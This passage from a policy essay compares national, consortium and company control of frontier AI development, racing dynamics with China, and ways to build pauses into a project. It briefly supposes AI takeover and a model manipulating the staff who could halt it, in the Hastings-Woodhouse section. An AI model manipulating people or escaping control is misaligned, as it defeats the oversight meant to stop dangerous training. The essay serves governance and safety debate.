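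Parts of this ranking look doubtful. Belfield thinks the US government would probably make the final decisions after consulting its partners, who could object or leave but not stop a training run. He ranks a national project second for safety but last for avoiding a race, and warns that other states might respond by racing and cutting corners. The pressure to hurry could then make a national project less safe than competing companies. The clear lead he describes depends on computing power remaining the main source of progress, since a more efficient training method could let a rival catch up with far fewer chips.

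MacAskill, in his Forethought note, tentatively prefers a consortium of democracies, mainly because it could provide more time. The consortium would ban frontier training outside its project, which would give it at least a short monopoly on AGI. He thinks the ability to pause for even a few months at a time during an intelligence explosion could be hugely valuable. Pooled resources might give the consortium a longer lead than the United States would have alone, and a monopoly would end the race among regulated companies. His main safety worry is that bureaucracy could let competitors catch up or lead to decisions so poor that the project loses control of its AI.

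MacAskill also considered a global project under the United Nations. It would be more likely to include China, and so to remove the most dangerous rival, but he thinks it is less feasible and could deadlock in the Security Council. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) treats a global project as one way to end an agreed halt. The project's members could choose how to divide their effort between development and safety research, while everyone else stayed under the original restrictions. The members could take their time because the race would already have stopped, but the project might need more cooperation between states than any earlier one.

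### The cases for Washington and for companies

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the US government would and should take charge of AGI within a few years. He thought a start-up should not control a superintelligence and could not protect it from Chinese spies. He also argued that a government project with a comfortable lead could use some of that lead to work on alignment once the intelligence explosion began. He assumed that the government could stay well ahead and would choose to give up part of its lead.

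Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, reject this plan. They argue that a developer has to move slowly both to notice problems and to solve them, so one that races will solve only the easiest. They rate the risk of losing control of AI as high for both an American national project and lightly regulated companies, and as low only for an internationally coordinated halt. They rate a national project as less risky than companies for misuse but more risky for war.

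The two researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards loss of control as the default result of building superintelligence soon. If that view is right, the choice between a company and a government matters much less than the choice between racing and stopping. Someone who expects alignment to be fairly easy has more reason to compare the lead-holders.

In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024, updated 2025), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson conclude that it is unclear how a single project would affect racing. They lean against one because it would concentrate power. This could also weaken safety, since fewer outsiders would have the expertise to expose bad practice, and the project would have no competitor to outdo on safety.

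Their conclusion depends partly on how dangerous misalignment is. Hadshar and Davidson put the risk of a misalignment catastrophe below 10%, which is lower than many researchers' estimates, and acknowledge that the danger of an AI takeover might outweigh their concerns about power. They haven't modelled the trade-off. Someone who shared their view of centralisation but thought a takeover was much more likely could reasonably prefer the single project.

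Bostrom would leave AGI to one or more companies with shareholders around the world, working under government rules. He doesn't rank the options by safety, and much of his argument is about fairness and what governments and investors would accept. But he thinks foreign governments and business leaders with shares in the American frontrunner might feel less need to race against it. Shareholders might also care about more than profit if the company's products could transform their own lives.

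*Who Can Say No?* (2026) points out that the largest funds own parts of nearly every large company in the world, and that those companies now use frontier AI for decisions about credit, hiring and supply. An AI accident could therefore damage most of what the funds own, which gives them a particular reason to care about safety. But Bostrom's plan needs the government to impose good rules, and he leaves open whether there should be one AGI company or many. If there are many, he notes, a competitor may sell what a careful company refuses to develop.

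### Should the government take over the companies?

In August 2026, the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders proposed turning OpenAI and Anthropic into national laboratories if investors abandon them (*If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*). Congress would oversee the laboratories, which would limit training according to its public costs and benefits and give up AGI as a goal.

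Abandoning the goal of AGI would probably do more for safety than changing who owns a laboratory, because a laboratory that isn't trying to build superintelligence has much less reason to race towards it. But investors haven't abandoned the companies, and a government that seized them out of fear of China would be unlikely to drop the goal. Schneier and Sanders would also match researchers' pay to civil service levels and let anyone dissatisfied leave. Some of those who left would presumably join private companies that were still racing.

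In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) calls for the government to take the AI companies without compensating their owners. He cites a senior Anthropic researcher, Evan Hubinger, who put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. Ackerman is appalled that people who believe this keep building AI, but government employees could believe it and keep building too. He would use the Defense Production Act, which Hegseth had threatened to use against Anthropic's limits on military use, so the power to seize a company could make it less careful as easily as more careful.

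Adam Thierer opposes full government ownership and softer forms such as government shareholdings. In R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he argues that officials would choose which firms and technical solutions to support, and that competition and innovation would suffer. He prefers broad taxes or rules that apply to everyone. His objection is strong for ordinary software, but near the brink, slower progress in capabilities could be an advantage, provided that alignment research didn't slow down as much and China didn't take the lead.

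### If China speeds up too

Hadshar and Davidson note that faster American development could reduce racing later, because a larger American lead would leave more time for caution. A single American project could speed up development by combining the chips that several companies now use separately. But China might respond by combining its own chips, trying harder to steal the American model, or trying to slow the United States down, for example by blockading Taiwan.

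An example shows how much depends on China's response. Suppose that at their present pace the United States would reach the brink in 14 months and China in 21, and that centralising makes American development 25% faster.

| China's response | United States arrives | China arrives | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No centralisation, so no response | 14 months | 21 months | 7 months |
| Keeps its present pace | 11.2 months | 21 months | 9.8 months |
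| Becomes 15% faster | 11.2 months | 18.3 months | 7.1 months |
| Becomes 25% faster | 11.2 months | 16.8 months | 5.6 months |

A Chinese speed-up of only 15% cancels almost all of the gain. If both countries become 25% faster, the American lead shrinks, because China has further to go and so saves more time. Under the earlier assumptions, a three-month pause would then carry a 27% risk of being overtaken, up from 21%. Both countries would also reach the brink sooner, with less alignment research done.

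Barnett and Scher think that leaving AI to companies would alarm China less than a military project would, but that may no longer be true. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* reports that Chinese analysts already see the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, and the company's engineers working at the NSA, as proof that Washington will put national security above a private company's values. American analysts, similarly, often assume that Beijing effectively controls its AI companies.

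China could respond to an American project without nationalising its companies. According to the Cairo Review, Beijing can already steer them through the supply of computing power, government purchases and technical standards, and a blunt takeover might drive away the researchers it needs. An American project would therefore probably provoke some response, but nobody knows whether it would be closer to 5% or 25%.

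### Rules for several companies

The case for a single project is weaker if a government can slow all its companies at once. Hadshar and Davidson think it is fairly feasible to regulate the worst effects of racing between Western companies. They suggest that companies could be required to get a central body's approval before training any significantly more capable AI. This could provide some of the time that a monopoly would, while leaving several companies able to check one another's work.

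*Who Can Say No?* notes that an agreement among the laboratories doesn't bind them. The government would therefore have to enforce a common pause. It apparently managed this for code-breaking research, but Hadshar and Davidson accept that good regulation may be too hard in a field as new as AI safety. A single project could more easily agree on when to stop. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that such a project could set one list of danger thresholds without worrying that the least careful domestic company would gain by ignoring them.

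### How a consortium could get ahead

Bostrom doubts that any feasible project modeled on CERN would be large enough to gain a commanding lead. Even a huge one would leave other countries and companies free to compete unless they agreed to stop. MacAskill's consortium would ban its members from competing with it and offer other countries cheap access to AI if they stop training frontier models. The two largely agree about what a monopoly requires, but Bostrom is much less hopeful that governments will accept those requirements.

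A consortium would start at the frontier if it hired OpenAI or Anthropic, but well behind it without an American company. Belfield imagines American allies building a rival project with Dutch and East Asian chip technology, British and Canadian researchers, and cheap electricity from countries such as France. Withholding these resources would also slow an American project. He considers this plan second-best, partly because Japan and South Korea rely on the United States for their defence.

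The time needed to set up the project is another disadvantage. Belfield's plan begins with a pilot that waits for the next generation of chips. Members then decide whether to go ahead with each larger training run, a decision he expected every one or two years. That would give cautious members regular chances to refuse, but companies now release new frontier models within months of each other. If governments began to negotiate a consortium near the brink, it would probably start too late to have any lead.

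### Pausing a project founded to win

Aschenbrenner's plan works only if leaders who have promised to beat China are willing to stop while they are ahead. Hadshar and Davidson suspect that centralising development would make stopping harder, even with a longer lead, because the project's supporters would have heard for years that they were in a race. The Manhattan Project continued after its original rival was no longer competing.

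The worked example shows why a longer lead might not be enough. In the table above, the most favourable response from China gives the United States a lead of 9.8 months. A public-minded decision-maker needed a lead of 7.2 months to justify a three-month pause, but a state that dreaded its rival needed 13.5 months. If founding the project turned a public-minded government into one that dreaded its rival, the United States would have a longer lead but be less willing to pause.

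Barnett and Scher think one advantage of centralisation is that fewer projects would have to halt. They ask how a national project could recognise that its strategy was too dangerous and switch to working for an international halt. The people in charge might have to give up their power, so the project would need to reward them for reporting bad news. Barnett and Scher also suggest that civilian advisers, cautious leaders and even the bureaucracy that MacAskill fears might make a project less determined to race.

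### Does the kind of lead-holder still matter in the last months?

Bostrom doubts that ordinary regulation could keep up with an intelligence explosion. He compares the explosion to a military campaign, which officers have to run by judgment because nobody can write rules fast enough. The faster AI develops, the more the result depends on the values and competence of a few individuals. If AI made research ten times faster, a review board that took 30 days to decide would be ruling on a model as outdated as a ten-month-old model is today, unless work had stopped in the meantime.

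A careful chief executive could therefore be safer than a reckless president, or vice versa. Whether a company, government or consortium held the lead would still affect who became its leader and who could remove them. Directors can dismiss a chief executive in an afternoon, while Congress needs much longer to remove an American president. A consortium's leader might need the support of several governments, which would make an extreme choice less likely but might also delay a replacement.

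Staff would lose much of their influence once AI did most of their work. If human researchers contributed only a twentieth of the progress, a year-long strike by all of them would delay a company by about 18 days, though they could still warn the public. This loss of influence would reduce caution more at companies than in a secret government project, because staff on a secret project never had much freedom to leave for a competitor or speak out.

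Customers might also lose influence, because a company that kept its best model for its own research would no longer have to persuade outsiders to trust that model. But it would still need chips and electricity, so suppliers, investors and the host government would keep some control over its pace.

### A company under government control

The lead-holder at the brink may well be a company that the government already partly controls. The Cairo Review argues that soft nationalisation is under way in the United States. It expects officials first to demand information about models and data centres, then to gain a say over particular training runs and releases, and later to bring the company into classified work and give it priority for chips and power. Outright seizure becomes a serious option only if these measures fail or a crisis occurs.

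By July 2026 the government had approved OpenAI's and Anthropic's strongest models before their wide release, which Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) describes as unthinkable only months earlier. The companies had to negotiate with several agencies that sometimes disagreed. According to the Cairo Review, a dangerous new capability, a training run that officials discovered too late, military dependence on AI or a Chinese breakthrough could push Washington to intervene further. All of these become more likely near the brink, so control could change hands just when a mistake would be hardest to correct.

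Bostrom thinks dividing power between a company and a government could give each a kind of veto. As in a consortium, the effect depends on what the veto blocks. Suppose each has an independent 20% chance of wanting to stop after a worrying test.

| Who can stop the training run | Chance that it stops |
|---|---|
| Either the company or the government | 36% |
| The government alone | 20% |
| Only both together | 4% |

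Soft nationalisation is therefore safest if officials can order a company to halt but can't order it to resume. The government's existing powers only partly fit this pattern. Export controls can block the use of a model, but the Defense Production Act can make a company put government orders first. A president in a hurry could use the Act to press a company that wanted to wait.

### Preparing to stop before the project starts

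Hastings-Woodhouse asks how a government project could ensure that it is able to pause, without taking a position on whether the United States should centralise AGI development. Her answer relies on leaders making decisions before they know how close the race is.

Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run by contacting one designated person. That person would have no contact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. Staff would have to justify the halt to the project's compliance and risk teams within about an hour, and more senior people would have to approve each extension. The president could also order a halt, but the board would have the final say on whether to resume. Toyota similarly lets any factory worker who suspects a fault stop the production line.

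Giving staff the right to halt a run would restore some of the influence they lose when AI does their work, because the right doesn't depend on their being hard to replace. Staff could also use it for sabotage, so longer pauses would need senior approval. If AI could become dangerous within hours, even a short wait for permission might be too long, so Hastings-Woodhouse considers a right to stop immediately the safer choice.

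Her plan also includes pauses that nobody has to request. Before starting pretraining, moving on to the next stage of training, using a model inside the project or giving it new permissions, the team would have to present evidence that the step would be safe. Work could continue only if a supermajority of the board agreed. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks complete safety cases for very advanced models may not be possible by the time developers can train them, so she expects pauses will probably be necessary.

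Most of these measures would also work in a company or a consortium. Hadshar and Davidson similarly think that whether either arrangement is done well or badly matters much more than whether the West has one project or several. A company would find such rules harder to keep if its competitors ignored them, as would a government if China kept developing AI. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore wants the project to work from the start on ways to verify an international agreement, and to plan for diplomacy in case it discovers an unacceptable risk. An American president who had to stop development could then offer Beijing a verifiable agreement.
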